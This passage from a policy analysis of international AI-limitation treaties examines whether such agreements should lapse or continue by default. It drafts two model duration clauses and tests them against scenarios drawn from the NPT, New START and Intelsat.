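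An agreement that continues by default has no such date. If a conference fails, nobody gains the right to train a larger model, so members have less reason to prepare for failure. But the agreement may outlive its usefulness, and a member that benefits from the restrictions can keep them by blocking every change. Finke rates an agreement with no provision for relaxing its limits as poor at preserving sovereignty, and warns that a government with too little freedom is more likely to break the rules. A continuing agreement therefore needs a right to withdraw in an emergency, a way for members to end it together, and a quick way to update its technical limits. Scher and colleagues provide for quick updates by letting a technical body change many of the definitions, subject to the Executive Council's veto.

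Continuation seems the better default for limits on the most advanced systems. Members that keep an unnecessary limit for another year lose some of the benefits of better AI, but they can correct the mistake at the next vote. If the limit lapses by accident and somebody trains a dangerous system, the harm may be impossible to undo. This argument depends on how dangerous the systems are. A government that thought the risks small and the benefits large would reasonably prefer to let the limits lapse by default.

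Lapse is a sensible default for modest or experimental agreements, such as one to exchange reports of AI accidents, where a gap of a few months would do little harm. It would be a poor default for a joint laboratory like the one in Forethought's plan. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model, its leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and the organisation would own the results. If the organisation ceased to exist because its members missed a deadline, they would have to divide all this without any rules for doing so.

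The default could be a partial or temporary extension. An agreement could release its members from the training limit on a fixed date but keep inspectors in the data centres for another year, so that everyone could see whether a race had begun. Or it could keep the limit for a year after a failed conference, which is roughly what Russia proposed for New START. Had New START included such a clause, it would have taken effect without the American response that Russia's offer needed.

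### Drafting points from Article X.2

A duration clause should state what happens if the members make no valid decision, whatever the reason. A conference can deadlock, meet too late or never open. If the clause covers only a failed vote, the outcome in the other cases will be open to legal dispute.

The clause should give a calendar date and time, and schedule the decision well before then. Article X.2 put the conference after the 25th anniversary, which is one reason it was hard to say when the NPT could have lapsed. A date is also safer than an event. Forethought's five years would begin when somebody developed AGI, and members could disagree about whether that had happened. The draft provides for an expert committee to decide "if necessary", but does not specify who would appoint it. The dispute over resolution 2231 on Iran arose from a similar weakness, because the default depended on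 a contested notice. Forethought's fallback date of 2045 limits the damage, but members might have been arguing for years by then.

Article X.2 was fairly clear about who counted towards the majority, and a drafter could keep its rule that absent states count. Weighted votes need more care. In Forethought's draft, members vote in proportion to their investment, and amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the "vote share". The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founding members 15 per cent in total, which together is just enough. But companies, which have no vote, could buy up to 23 per cent. If they bought all of it and their shares were excluded from the count, the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the vote (52 of the remaining 77 points) and could amend the treaty alone. Forethought's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring the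 agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits this requirement.

Members also need to know whether a decision requires a vote. Iraq challenged the 1995 decision on this point. A clause can let members adopt a decision without a vote if no state objects, and specify how to count the states present. It can also settle in advance whether ballots are secret, which the NPT parties never did.

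The agreement should include a rule for recesses. If it has a lapse date, a recess should not postpone that date, because a simple majority could then prolong the agreement by adjourning repeatedly. If the agreement continues by default, a recess is harmless, but members who want a decision need a way to reconvene the conference.

Somebody has to certify the result, preferably somebody more neutral than the NPT's depositary governments. The 2023 compute cap draft names the UN Secretary-General as depositary, which is a better choice. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the obvious candidate would be the Executive Council, but its founding members would be the two states with the most at stake. A government that disputes the result should be able to challenge it before a standing panel with a short deadline, because an opinion from the International Court of Justice could arrive after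 a race in AI was well under way.

The clause should also state whether later conferences may decide again, which Article X.2 left in doubt. New START let its parties extend it by up to five years but provided for no further extension. If the members of an AI agreement are to choose regularly whether to extend it, the text has to provide for more than one decision.

Finally, other agreements may depend on the main one, as many inspection agreements depended on the NPT. The 1964 Intelsat agreement specified that when a party left, its partner in a second agreement on finance and operations automatically left that one too, but still had to pay its debts. An AI agreement might be linked to arrangements on inspections, chip exports and shared research. Its drafters should decide which of these would end when it does.

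### Two model clauses

The clauses below are illustrations for an invented agreement that limits the training of advanced AI. It has 20 member states and enters into force on 1 January 2027. In Illustration A, the agreement lapses unless the members renew it.

> 1. This Agreement ends for all Parties at 24:00 UTC on 31 December 2031 unless, by 1 October 2031, more than half of the Parties vote to extend it by a stated period of up to five years. They may vote at a conference or in writing.
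> 2. A vote for a longer period also counts as a vote for every shorter one. The longest period with a majority prevails.
> 3. The same rules apply at the end of each extension, and voting closes three months before the new end date.
> 4. The delay, suspension or failure of a conference does not change these dates.
> 5. Parties shall admit inspectors under the linked Inspection Agreement for 12 months after this Agreement ends.

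In Illustration B, the agreement continues unless the members end it.

> 1. This Agreement remains in force indefinitely unless the Parties end it under paragraph 2.
> 2. The Depositary shall convene a conference in September 2031 and every five years thereafter. If more than half of the Parties vote at a conference to end this Agreement, it ends for all of them 12 months after the Depositary certifies the result.
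> 3. The delay, suspension or failure of a conference does not affect this Agreement. One third of the Parties may at any time require the Depositary to convene another conference within six months, with the same powers.
> 4. Parties shall admit inspectors under the linked Inspection Agreement for as long as this Agreement is in force and for 12 months afterwards.

Both would share a paragraph on counting.

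> The Depositary shall publish a list of the Parties on 1 July each year. "More than half of the Parties" means more than half of the states on the latest list, whether or not they take part. All votes are public. If a conference adopts a decision without objection, every Party present counts as voting for it. The Depositary shall certify the result within seven days. Within 14 days, a Party may challenge the certificate before the standing panel of three arbitrators, which shall rule within 60 days of the certificate. If the panel does not rule in time, the certificate stands.

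Under Illustration A, voting closes on 1 October and the panel must rule by 7 December, more than three weeks before the agreement could end. The 12 months in both clauses match the shortest planned construction time Finke gives for a data centre that draws a gigawatt, so a member could not build one from scratch and start using it before the inspectors left.

The agreement would include both clauses alongside an emergency withdrawal clause like the NPT's. Neither of the two covers the training limit, which members would need to update far more often than every five years.

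### Testing the clauses

The table shows the result of four events under the two illustrations and under the wording of Article X.2, with its 25-year period shortened to five. Any majority needs 11 of the 20 states.

| Event | Article X.2 wording | Illustration A (lapse) | Illustration B (continuation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott: ten states stay away and the other ten vote to keep the agreement | No decision, and states dispute whether the agreement is in force | Ends on 31 December 2031 | In force |
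| Three-way split: eight states want the longest extension available, seven want two years and five want the agreement to end | No decision, and the same dispute | Extended by two years, with 15 votes | In force, with only five votes to end it |
| Late conference: it opens eight months after the planned date | Probably in force until the conference decides, but some states could claim that it ended after five years | Ends on 31 December 2031 unless 11 states vote in writing by 1 October | In force, and the conference can still vote to end it |
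| Contested count: ten states clearly vote for a change, and two rival governments claim the eleventh vote | Either a valid decision or none, with nobody named to rule | The panel rules before the end date | In force while the panel rules, and for about a year if the vote to end it was valid |

The boycott shows the main danger of a lapse clause. Ten states can end the agreement without casting a vote, even if the other ten all support it. Under Illustration B, the same ten would have to attend and persuade an eleventh to join them to end the agreement. But Illustration B would also let ten states that liked the restrictions keep them in force forever by not attending.

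Illustration A saves the agreement in the three-way split because it counts a vote for a longer extension as a vote for the shorter ones too. A state that wants five years presumably prefers two years to none. Under the elimination ballot planned for 1995, the last remaining proposal could still have fallen short of the votes it needed. Illustration A's way of counting would not help if the members also disagreed about the agreement's content.

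Illustration B gives a less satisfactory result at first, because the agreement has no end date even though 12 of the 20 states wanted it to end within two years. The continuation reading of Article X.2 faced the same objection. Paragraph 3 partly answers that objection, because after two years the seven states that wanted a short extension could join the five that wanted none, call another conference and end the agreement with 12 votes.

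A late conference would threaten the agreement most under Illustration A. An emergency like the COVID-19 pandemic could leave governments too busy to send in written votes, even if all 20 wanted the agreement to survive. They could still save it by unanimously agreeing to an extension before the end of December. Under Illustration B, they could put off dealing with the agreement until the emergency was over.

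If governments would sign only with a lapse clause, a drafter could reduce the risk of an accidental ending by borrowing another idea from Intelsat. For Intelsat's most important decisions, the UK Foreign Office text required votes that exceeded the largest member's share by at least 12.5 points. If certain urgent matters, such as budgets and launches, went undecided for 60 days, a margin of 8.5 points was enough. Under a similar fallback in Illustration A, if no extension had 11 votes by 1 October, a simple majority of those voting could extend the agreement once, for one year. In the boycott, the ten states that took part would then have kept it in force until the end of 2032. The other ten could have prevented this only by turning up and voting against it.
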